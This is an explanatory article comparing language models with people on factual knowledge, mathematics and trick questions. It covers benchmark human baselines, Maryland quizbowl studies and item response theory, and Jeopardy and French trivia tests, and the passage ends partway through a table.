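# Language models and people compared on knowledge, mathematics and trick questions

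## The claim and how people are compared with models

Researchers usually compare people with language models by giving both the same questions and counting the right answers. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same questions under stated conditions.

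From about 2021 to 2024, language models generally outscored most people on factual questions but did worse than people on mathematics and trick questions. *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives an early and somewhat broader version of this claim as its first takeaway. It reports that AI had passed human performance on several benchmarks, including English understanding, but still trailed people on competition-level mathematics, visual commonsense reasoning and planning.

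As of December 2026, only the part of the claim about facts still holds as stated. In mathematics, models have overtaken people. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and found better bounds on the gaps between prime numbers. People have at most a small lead on trick questions. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, reports that scores on SimpleBench, a benchmark of such questions, had risen close to the average person's by May 2026. Scores change so quickly that they are hard to interpret without the date and the name of the model.

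### How a language model learns to answer

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describe the collections of that time as holding all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A network predicts the next word after "The capital of Peru is" better if its parameters somehow encode that the answer is Lima, so pretraining gives it a great deal of factual knowledge, although nobody teaches it facts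 one by one.

A pretrained model can be tested on multiple-choice questions without further training. Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a question with four options and the word "Answer:", compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its choice. But such a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed by good responses.

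Most developers then add reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or an automatic check. During the training of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the model produced groups of answers and the training method compared them against predefined rules, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Mathematics suits this kind of training well because a program can often tell whether a final answer is right.

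A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In one worked example that testers show to models, a recessive allele causes a cancer in 1 person out of 400, and the task is to find what share of people carry the allele but are not expected to get the disease. If q is the frequency of the allele, then q² = 1/400, so q = 0.05. The other allele has frequency p = 0.95, so carriers make up 2pq = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 38/400 of the population. The model uses each line it writes to help predict the next, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in a single prediction.

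A reasoning model is one whose training, mostly reinforcement learning, has taught it to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first prominent one. The gain is clearest when testers run the same model with and without extended thinking. The example about the allele comes from *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard for graduate-level science questions run by the testing company Vals AI. On it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 67.4% without extended thinking and 75.3% with it, using about 13,600 tokens a question instead of 1,800. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 79.6% to 85.9%. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash from September 2025 did worse with thinking (76.5%) than without (81.6%), but both runs used around 6,300 tokens a question, so the two settings may not have differed much in how much working the model did.

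### Three kinds of question

A person or model answers a knowledge question by recalling a fact, with little or no working out. An example is "What do the letters PEMDAS stand for?", which refers to an American school mnemonic for the order of operations in arithmetic. A mathematics question needs working out even when every fact is at hand. One problem from the test that Hendrycks and colleagues built is to convert 42 baps into daps, given that four daps are worth seven yaps and five yaps are worth three baps. The units are made up, so there is nothing to recall, and two conversions give the answer, 40 daps.

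The wording of a trick question suggests a wrong answer, but simple reasoning leads to the right one. For example, should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a nearby car wash? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Epoch AI noted that some models still recommended walking in May 2026.

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a simple example of the difference between knowledge and mathematics in GPT-3. The model correctly spelled out PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of operations, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. They guessed that models learn to describe a procedure from pretraining more readily than they learn to carry it out.

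These categories overlap, however. "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" counts as high school mathematics in their test, but it is also a trick question by ordinary standards. Subtraction gives 75, which is among the options, but the right answer is 76 because both ends count. Questions can also be tricky by accident. Epoch AI's newsletter mentions a word problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got wrong in spring 2026 and that people get wrong as well, though its writer probably did not intend a trick.

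Quiz questions can also need inference. In another example on Vals AI's page, a chemist leaves the lab complaining that "my compounds are on top of each other." The right answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. To choose it, a test-taker has to realize that the chemist is talking about chromatography, a technique for separating mixtures, and remember that compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance in it. They also have to ignore the literal picture of a pile, which one of the wrong options encourages. A score on "knowledge" or "mathematics" therefore nearly always reflects a mixture of abilities, and the mixture differs between benchmarks.

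### The exams behind the claim about knowledge

The claim that models know more than most people comes in large part from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

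Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, scored 34.5% on the test without any special training in the subjects. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, and no panel of experts took the whole test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile score of real test-takers on the exams the questions were based on (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where they had no such score.

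In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on an academic exam, which was better than ordinary people but only about half the expert estimate. Its advantage over ordinary people comes partly from breadth, since its pretraining text covers law, chemistry and US foreign policy, and hardly anyone has studied all three.

The same results show the weakness in mathematics. GPT-3 averaged 50.4% in the social sciences and 36.7% in science, technology and mathematics, and nine of its ten worst subjects were heavy on calculation. It also did badly on professional law and moral scenarios, so the split between facts and calculation was never exact.

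The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models were above 90% on MMLU by January 2026. It is hard to tell from this test alone whether they have passed the experts. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) criticizes developers for often producing their MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, and Stanford HAI puts the effect of prompt wording at 4 to 5%. In 2020, GPT-3's score dropped from 43.9% to 37.7% when the prompt left out the solved examples. These effects are larger than a lead of a point or two over the experts' estimated 89.8%, but much smaller than the models' lead of more than fifty points over the Mechanical Turk workers.

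GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), from November 2023, was designed to be harder, with questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, explained on the Epoch AI podcast that experts wrote the questions and tried each other's, so that the makers could check whether physicists really failed the chemistry questions. Experts who had a PhD in the field or were working toward one got 65%. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% even with web access, a figure repeated in *All evaluations*, an overview by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

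Most published GPQA scores for models use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, compared with an expert baseline of 70%. This was roughly how GPT-3 had compared with people on MMLU, near or slightly above educated non-specialists and far below specialists. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% and became the first model to pass the higher expert baseline that Stanford HAI uses, 81.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 96.0% in September 2026, and the five other models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

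By then the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to separate them. On Vals AI's September 2026 list, the ten best models are within 2.3 points of each other, a difference of four or five answers out of 198, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond under legacy evaluations, along with MMLU's harder successor MMLU-Pro and two mathematics benchmarks. Burnham dates the saturation of GPQA to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, and considers that a good lifespan for a benchmark.

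The same has happened to short text-only benchmarks generally. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, reviewed 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that a model from at least one of the three had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the rest, 60% dated from 2025. Eighty percent is a loose threshold, and Deveci and Ataman suspect that some of the scores are due to contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. MMLU is an obvious candidate for contamination because its questions were taken from public websites.

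### What a human baseline depends on

The largest differences in these scores come from who took the test. On GPQA, specialists scored 31 points higher than skilled outsiders. On MMLU, Mechanical Turk workers scored 55 points below the estimated score for experts. GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 both scored between those two groups, so each could be called better or worse than people, depending on the group used for comparison.

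The choice of questions also affects the human score. GPQA's expert baseline is variously given as 65%, about 70% and 81.2%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a documentation page for a widely used set of test programs, gives both 65% and 69.7%. The 81.2% is for the Diamond subset, 198 questions chosen partly because expert validators had got them right and most non-experts had not. That selection raises the experts' score, which makes 81.2% a high standard, but models have still exceeded it.

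Test conditions also affect the comparison. People from outside the field scored 34% on GPQA with web access, which is a fairly generous baseline, and they would presumably have scored lower without it. A time limit can instead lower people's scores. On LongBench v2, a test of questions about very long documents, human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes for each question, and the best model in the 2025 study scored 57.7%. With an afternoon for each question, the experts would quite possibly have beaten the model.

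Finally, researchers have to choose how to turn several people's answers into one number. A baseline can be a single person's score, an average, a high percentile (as in the MMLU estimate) or the best of a group. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams averaged 19%, but about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model o4-mini scored about 22%, which is above the teams' average but below their combined result. Most of the teams scored between 13% and 26%, so a baseline from only one or two teams would have depended heavily on which teams took part.

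Model scores also depend on test conditions. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond in a December 2025 run reported by Inspect Evals and 86.6% in Vals AI's run. The first score is about the same as the 65% expert baseline, while the second is above every quoted expert baseline.

The same mark on the same exam may mean different things for a person and a model. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this point to VentureBeat in the GPT-4 period. A biology exam doesn't test whether a candidate understands that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, because every human candidate does. A good mark is therefore evidence that a person has a lot of background knowledge the exam didn't test, but it might not be for a model. Davis had found language models of that time failing very elementary mathematics problems stated in plain words, while GPT-4 was scoring highly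 on advanced mathematics exams.

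## Quiz players against language models

Quiz players are an unusually good comparison group for language models because they know a great deal, they answer hard questions for fun, and practice websites keep records of thousands of their answers. Most of this research comes from the University of Maryland, where the computer scientist Jordan Boyd-Graber, a quiz player since high school, has been building question-answering systems for nearly 15 years. The group's largest comparison, from 2024, covers 155 players and about 70 AI systems. More recently, the researchers have had people and AI systems play in the same tournaments, as both opponents and teammates.

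### How quizbowl works

Quizbowl is an academic quiz between two teams. A moderator reads out a tossup, a paragraph of about five clues that starts with the most obscure one and ends with a giveaway. Any player may interrupt by pressing a buzzer. A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses 5 points and bars the player's team from answering that tossup again. The team that answers the tossup correctly then gets a bonus, a three-part question that teammates can discuss.

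*Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), an article in the University of Maryland's magazine, reprints a practice tossup about an economist. The first clue describes an experiment in which he needed nearly a year to license a small garment workshop. Later clues mention his phrase "dead capital" and his book *The Other Path*, and the last asks for a Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador. Someone who has read Hernando de Soto could buzz during the first sentence, while other players would have to wait for the last clue. A single tossup therefore tests the same fact several times, with an easier clue each time.

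The game also tests whether players can judge how likely their answers are to be right. A player whose answer is right with probability p can expect 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 points from buzzing, which is positive when p is above one third. The sensible threshold is higher, because a wrong buzz also leaves the question to the other team.

In 2011, IBM's Watson, which ran on ninety servers, defeated the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the television show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants must wait for the end of the clue. By 2023, according to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), the language models GPT-3.5 and Bard could match or beat Watson on the original contest questions. In quizbowl, however, people were still winning in May 2019, when four *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA, the Maryland system of the time, by 190 points to 160. According to Carroll, the computer was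 at least as quick and accurate on plain facts, such as the melting point of an element. It did worse on what Roger Craig, one of the four, called "squishy questions", which require lateral thinking. Craig guessed that the champions would have won about 60% of any rematches.

### Turning game records into a test

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, looked for the same division in a much larger set of answers. They used logs from Protobowl, a website where people practice quizbowl, and made several test items from each question by adding one clue at a time. For example, the first clue in a question about the piano is that Paul Wittgenstein commissioned concertos for the instrument for the left hand alone. The next clue names its inventor, Bartolomeo Cristofori, and another explains that its original name referred to playing both loud and soft. The first item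 contains only the first clue, the second contains the first two, and so on. This gave 3,042 items, mostly on subjects such as history, literature and science.

A language model can answer every one of these items, but a person answers each question only once, when they choose to buzz, so most of the human data are missing. The researchers filled in some of the missing data by assuming that clues only get easier. A player who buzzes after the Cristofori clue and says "piano" also counts as right on every longer version of the question. A player who says "harpsichord" also counts as wrong on the shorter version.

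The assumption is reasonable, but it probably overstates people's accuracy on the early clues. A player who waits for the last clue and answers correctly has no recorded result on the first, although they may well have had no idea at that point. People's scores on first clues therefore come largely from players who felt sure enough to buzz, along with those who later got the question wrong. The models could not choose to wait. The assumption could also lower people's scores, since a player can be right about an early clue and then be confused by a later one, but this must be less common.

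There was also too little data on most individuals. Only five players had answered more than 1,500 questions, and most had tried a few dozen. Gor and colleagues therefore combined players of similar skill into "human agents" of 1, 5, 10 or 15 people, with five agents of each size. The sizes of these 20 agents add up to 155, the number of players in the study, so each player seems to belong to only one agent. When several members of an agent had answered the same question, the majority answer counted. If there was no majority, the researchers drew an answer at random in proportion to the votes.

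The grouping makes it hard to say what "human" means in the results. The members of a 15-player agent never talked to each other, so the agent is neither a person nor a real team. When only one member tried a question, the group's answer is that member's, so the group gets credit for covering more subjects than any one member could. The results for single players rest on five people, who were very likely the site's most devoted users. All 155 players were experienced, so none of the agents resembles the general public, and they are a far stronger human baseline than the Mechanical Turk workers who took MMLU.

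The AI systems were just as mixed. They included search programs that fetch Wikipedia pages, small models that had only been pretrained, models further trained to follow instructions, large commercial models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and search programs combined with a model. Some search programs scored a point if the answer appeared anywhere in the pages they fetched, which is easier than having to name it. The language models saw one solved example and had to reply with a word or short phrase, which left no room for a chain of thought. The study predates the spread of reasoning models.

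The most serious worry is contamination, meaning that the models may have trained on the quiz questions. The questions behind Protobowl have been public since 2011, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the commercial models trained on. Gor and colleagues therefore warned against interpreting near-perfect scores as superhuman ability.

### Item response theory and the CAIMIRA formula

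A plain percentage would hide the thing the researchers wanted to see, which was whether people and models find different questions hard. They started from item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its simplest form, each test-taker has a skill s, each question has a difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is

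p(correct) = σ(s − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. The chance rises to 0.73 if skill is higher by 1 and to 0.88 if it is higher by 2. A program then searches for the skills and difficulties that best fit the recorded right and wrong answers.

With one skill per test-taker, whoever has the higher number must have the better chance on every single question. The formula can't describe a model that is better at dates and a person who is better at hints, however much data it has. The Maryland method, CAIMIRA (short for Content-aware, Identifiable, and Multidimensional Item Response Analysis), gives everyone several skills instead:

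p(correct) = σ((s − d) · r).

Here s lists the skills, d lists a difficulty for each skill, and r lists relevance weights that add up to 1. The dot means multiplying each gap between skill and difficulty by its weight and adding the results.

In an invented example with two skills, recalling events and interpreting hints, a model has skills (2, 0), a person has skills (0.5, 1.5), and every question has difficulty (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting difficulty from skill gives gaps of (1.5, −0.5) for the model and (0, 1) for the person. On a question that mostly needs recall, with relevance (0.9, 0.1), the model's total is 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.3, and σ(1.3) gives it a 0.79 chance of answering correctly. The person's total is 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which gives a 0.52 chance. On a question that mostly needs interpretation, with relevance (0.2, 0.8), the model's total is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the person's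 is 0.8, so their chances are 0.48 and 0.69. The person does better on the second question because its relevance is different, while the skills and difficulties are the same.

CAIMIRA estimates relevance and difficulty from the wording of the question. A pretrained text encoder turns the question, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page into a list of numbers, and two simple formulas with learned settings convert those numbers into r and d. The method can therefore estimate how hard a new question is before anyone has tried it. Adding 1 to everyone's skill and to every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so there would be no unique solution. To prevent this shift, the researchers forced the average difficulty on each skill to be zero.

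### Where the models led and where people led

Gor and colleagues tried different numbers of skills and found that the predictions hardly improved beyond five. The program only produces numbers, so the researchers had to work out what each skill was. They checked which features of a question, such as its subject, its number of clues and its closeness to the Wikipedia article on the answer, went with a high weight on that skill. The names they chose are:

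- Abductive recall: working out from indirect hints what the question is about, and then recalling it. (Abduction is reasoning from evidence to its likeliest explanation.)
- History and events: connecting people, places and events in a question that makes clear what is missing.
- Scientific facts: knowledge of concepts, mostly from the sciences.
- Cultural records: who wrote, composed or did what, among well-known figures.
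- Complex semantics: getting through long, intricate sentences about popular events.

These names are interpretations, so they deserve less confidence than the scores do.

The large language models did best on history and events, where they often beat both people and search programs. The paper gives the example "This man was killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging the castle Charlus-Chabrol", to which the answer is Richard I of England. This obscure clue contains a named castle and an unusual death, and a model trained on text about either can connect them to the king.

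People did best on abductive recall, which Gor and colleagues also call conceptual reasoning. One of the hardest items was "Homer claimed that this place never has storms and is bound in aether". The answer is Mount Olympus. Homer is the only name in the clue, so a player has to work out what sort of place would be free of storms in Greek poetry.

The researchers also sorted the items into twelve clusters, grouping items with similar difficulty profiles. In the hardest cluster, abductive recall had an average relevance of 0.62, and the other four skills made up the rest. By the formula, a test-taker with zero on every skill would have roughly a 19% chance of correctly answering an item of that cluster's average difficulty, compared with about 91% in the easiest cluster. The table gives the accuracy of some of the agents, in percent, on all items, on the hardest cluster and on a cluster of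 medium difficulty about geopolitics.

| Test-taker | All items | Hardest indirect clues | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single player | 84.2 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Group of 15 players | 90.6 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 90.6 | 48.8 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9 | 49.5 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 76.2 | 99.3 |

A single player beat GPT-4 Turbo in only one of the twelve clusters, the hardest indirect clues, where the player led by almost 27 points. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model in the study, matched the single player on that cluster and beat the groups of 15 on the other eleven. People's lead over models in 2024 was therefore narrow and depended on the model.

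People's advantage may also have been smaller than it looks. Most items in the hardest cluster consist of a single clue, the case where filling in missing answers favors people. A score of 76% for one player is suspiciously high on clues that writers intended to be obscure, but it would make sense if many of the answers came from players who buzzed early because they happened to know.

These clues also may not test reasoning. The same cluster contains an item that asks in which book a character pours syrup all over his lunch (*To Kill a Mockingbird*), and another that asks what one can measure with Apollonius' theorem (the medians of a triangle). A player has to remember the syrup scene to answer the first, and people who read the book at school may remember it better than a model that has mostly seen summaries. Some of the human advantage in "abduction" could therefore be an advantage in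 remembering rare facts, such as small details from a book. The Homer clue seems closer to abduction.

The search programs' results fit the idea of indirectness better. Fetching more Wikipedia pages raised their scores on scientific facts but not on abductive recall, where the clues share few words with the article on the answer. Small models with only pretraining correctly answered 1.9% of the questions in the hardest cluster, compared with 14.1% for models further trained to follow instructions, though most of the instruction-trained models were also larger or newer.

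The comparisons above all use questions in English. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) covers a Japanese quiz app that publishes the share of players who get each question right. The paper's test of partial questions is simpler than Protobowl's, since GPT-4o received only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the text. Given the whole question, GPT-4o did better than Sarashina2, a model trained mainly on Japanese text.

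### Questions that quiz experts write against machines

If language models are weak on a certain sort of question, skilled quiz writers should be able to produce more questions of that sort. Researchers call this adversarial question writing. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the writers could see the models fail.

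Each writer picked a Wikipedia page whose title would be the answer. As they typed, the screen showed passages found by search programs and answers from two fairly small models, T5 and DistilBERT. It also highlighted the words that had led the models to their answers. The writer could then rephrase the clue until the systems got it wrong. ChatGPT was too slow to run during the writing, but it took part in the competition afterward.

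Twelve teams of writers produced 399 questions, and the researchers edited and used 184 of them in a contest between eight human and four machine teams. Some people but no machines correctly answered 90 of the questions. Nobody correctly answered another 73, and some machines but no people correctly answered only eight. The best human team outscored the machines by 79 to 21. One of the successful questions asks which islands a German admiral in Russian service named after an English captain, and not after the librettist of *HMS Pinafore* or the announcer of *Jeopardy!* All three men are called Gilbert, so the answer is the Gilbert Islands. The references to the other two Gilberts would help a quiz player but would lead a program that searches for matching text toward wrong answers.

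Writers can also beat a machine with a bad question. "What is the piece of clothing worn underneath the shirt?" has no definite answer, because "undershirt" would be right in some places and "pants" in others. To catch such questions, Sung and colleagues used a version of item response theory that multiplies the gap between a player's skill and a question's difficulty by a third number, discriminability. When discriminability is close to zero, skill makes little difference to the chance of a right answer, so the question does not separate strong players from weak ones well. Vague questions tended to be both difficult and low in discriminability. Of the questions written by trivia experts, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of those written by college students.

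The result shows that in 2023 good writers could still find questions that people answered and machines didn't. It can't show how common such questions are, because the writers kept changing their clues until the machines failed, and the machines they tested the clues on were weak even for the time.

### People and AI systems in the same tournament

The Maryland group then held two live tournaments in June 2025, one in person and one online. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) reports on 24 matches with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents. The players had between one and more than seven years of competitive experience, and several had been on national game shows. The agents had nicknames such as Magicarp, so nobody knew which model was behind them. The players formed nine teams, and each team chose two agents as teammates before playing, with the weakest team choosing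 first.

Outside participants built the agents in an open competition. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and some combined up to four model calls per answer. Their accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%, so "AI" in these results covers systems of very different ability.

On tossups, 20.0% of the players' buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of the agents'. If every wrong buzz lost the full 5 points, players averaged 7.0 points per buzz and agents 5.6. The agents' results would probably have been worse if they had played throughout, because teams could mute an AI teammate that kept making mistakes, and eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. In one game, an agent buzzed early in a clue about a work showing a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with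 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once.

Bonus questions gave a cleaner comparison because the researchers recorded three answers to each part. The players first agreed on their own guess, then saw the answers of their two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and decided on a final answer.

- The players' own first guess was right 42.8% of the time.
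- An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.
- Someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time.
- The final answer of the whole team was right 81.7% of the time.

The mixed teams beat the people alone and the AI alone. They even did better than always choosing correctly between the two agents, because people were sometimes right when both agents were wrong. People were also fairly good at judging the suggestions. When they didn't know the answer and the agents offered the right one, they generally accepted it. The confidence scores were of little use. When teams chose between conflicting answers on confidence alone, they were right 52.3% of the time, about the same as chance. Teams also often kept a wrong guess when one agent agreed with it, doing so in 64.5% of the 31 cases where the other agent had the right answer.

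The 42.8% figure probably understates what the players knew. Their first guess didn't count toward the score, and they knew help was coming, so they had little reason to struggle with a hard question. In about half the cases they had no answer or weren't confident in the one they gave.

The choice of questions matters even more. Expert writers aimed the rounds at known weaknesses, especially those of AI, such as wordplay, cultural references and spatial reasoning. They also tried to write bonus questions that neither people nor AI could answer well alone. The scores therefore can't be compared with scores on an ordinary quiz. Despite the focus on AI's weaknesses, 45% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for people, meaning that the AI agents' accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher, and only 11% were clearly harder for AI.

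In Carroll's article, Boyd-Graber says that "the computer is now better at answering questions than humans", and adds that he means humans who are good at the game. On one recent set of quizbowl questions, the AI system got about 70% right and people about 55%. People were still better at judging whether they knew an answer. Carroll describes a 2025 study by the same group in which the AI overestimated its chance of being right, while people estimated theirs more accurately. That would explain why the agents made more bad buzzes on the tossups, which penalize guessing, even though they did better on the bonuses.

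### Quizbowl in 2026

No published test appears to have compared a leading model of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, with people at quizbowl. The QANTA competition continued that year, but with older models. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* (2026), an announcement from the institute that co-sponsored it, invited teams to a tournament on June 27 and 28 in which clues could include photographs, maps or diagrams. Question writers were again asked to make the questions hard for AI but solvable by experts. The best overall entry on the leaderboard of QANTA (2026) ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from spring 2025.

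*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes how that entry was built. After each new piece of the question, its tossup agent asks the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is right, and it buzzes only when that probability reaches 0.90. In the official test, 72.5% of its buzzes were right. If the model's probabilities had been well calibrated, at least 90% would have been right, so the model was still far too confident.

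Many of the errors were near misses. During development the agent mistook Frodo for Bilbo and Nick Carraway for Jay Gatsby, so it had found the right book but could not yet tell which character the clues described. It was also too confident when a clue contained little besides a number. Das and Provath instructed it not to raise its confidence on the basis of a number alone, and they report that this reduced wrong buzzes on science questions.

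The leaderboard scores agents on tossups by replaying recorded human games. An agent gets 1 point for a right answer before the human buzzes and loses half a point for a wrong one. Das and Provath's agent averaged 0.238. It buzzed on 94.2% of questions and was right on 72.5% of its buzzes, so it would have averaged about 0.55 if it had always buzzed before the human. Its lower score suggests that the people in the recorded games often reached the right answer earlier. Das and Provath also report a "win rate" of 71.1%, but they define it as beating the average score of the other participants, while the leaderboard's definition concerns beating human players to the answer. Their win rate is therefore little evidence of how the agent compares with people.

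On bonus questions, where the agent sees the whole text and doesn't race anyone to answer, the entry using GPT-4.1 got 89.1% of the parts right. This score can't be compared with the earlier 42.8%, because the 2025 tournaments used different questions and no score has been published for the 2026 human players on these ones.

The closest thing to a test of newer models uses *Jeopardy!* clues rather than quizbowl questions. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, from August 2026, covers 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the show and a range of open models that can run on a single computer, with sizes from 4.7 to 19 gigabytes. It also checks the models on clues from after their training data ends, which quizbowl studies using questions from 2011 could not do. But *Jeopardy!* clues are short, and a model that reads the whole clue doesn't have to decide when to buzz, a skill at which human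 players still had the advantage in 2025.

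## Everyday trivia, rare facts and guessing

*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* uses *Jeopardy!* clues, which cover nearly every subject that quiz writers use, so it gives a rough idea of how much general knowledge a small model holds. It concentrates on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that anyone can download as a 9-gigabyte file. The model answered 67.0% of the 529,939 clues correctly, taking about 4.6 hours on a single graphics card.

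| System | Clues | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, all clues | 2011 contest | 75.4% |
| Watson, only the clues it chose to answer | 2011 contest | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all clues | 529,939 | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, clues aired from 2025 on | 8,950 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, sample of all clues | 300 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, sample of clues from 2025 on | 300 | 95% |

The comparison with Watson is loose because Watson's figures come from one contest of two games. Qwen's 67.0% is probably too low, because a program marked the answers by comparing their wording with the official response. In earlier tests, a second check by a language model accepted another 3 to 5% as correct. The study has no accuracy figures for human contestants, so it can't show whether any of these systems beats people.

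On a smaller sample of 1,384 clues, which did include the second check, five open-weight models scored between 58.2% and 73.9%. Phi-3-14B scored lowest, below the smaller Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (67.9%). The researchers attributed this to Phi-3's training text, which favored reasoning and code over broad trivia.

The clues from 2025 on test for contamination. Old *Jeopardy!* clues are all over the internet, but these aired after Qwen2.5's training ended, and its accuracy fell by only two points. The test is weaker for Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model whose training data may well include clues from 2025. Its 95% accuracy is still impressive, but it may have memorized some of the answers.

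A clue's dollar value reflects how hard the writers expect people to find it, but it made little difference to Qwen2.5-14B. The model correctly answered 71% of the easy clues, 66% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones. The kind of clue mattered much more. The model got 88% of science clues and 87% of clues about places, but 58% of wordplay clues (such as anagrams and hidden words) and 48% of clues from Final Jeopardy, the single hard clue that ends each game. This fits the quizbowl results, where models did worst on indirect hints.

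### A French quiz on 288 topics

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) looked for the limits of models' factual knowledge in more ordinary subjects. Their July 2026 benchmark, TriviaRoomQA, takes its questions from OpenQuizzDB, a free collection of quizzes written for people. It has 8,640 French questions, 30 on each of 288 topics, spread over three levels (beginner, confirmed and expert). Of these, 3,300 also exist in English, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. SimpleQA, a well-known 2024 benchmark of short factual questions, has 4,326 questions on 10 broad topics, all in English, so it shows much less about which subjects or languages cause models trouble.

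TriviaRoomQA tested 30 small and medium-sized open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It did not include any frontier models, the strongest available, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold for commercial systems.

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to the text of each option as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable option as its answer. The models could not write a chain of thought or decline to answer. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters scored between 35% and 64%, and larger ones between 41% and 72%. The average was 53%.

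The table shows the average score of the 30 models in 11 of the 24 categories. The last column roughly corrects for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its score should be k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives (score − 0.25)/0.75.

| Category | Questions | Average score | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 180 | 69% | 59% |
| Mathematics | 90 | 67% | 56% |
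| Geography | 240 | 63% | 51% |
| General knowledge | 600 | 58% | 44% |
| Sport | 630 | 52% | 36% |
| People | 1,440 | 50% | 33% |
| News | 960 | 50% | 33% |
| Movies | 1,080 | 49% | 32% |
| Food | 480 | 47% | 29% |
| Nature | 150 | 47% | 29% |
| Music | 210 | 46% | 28% |

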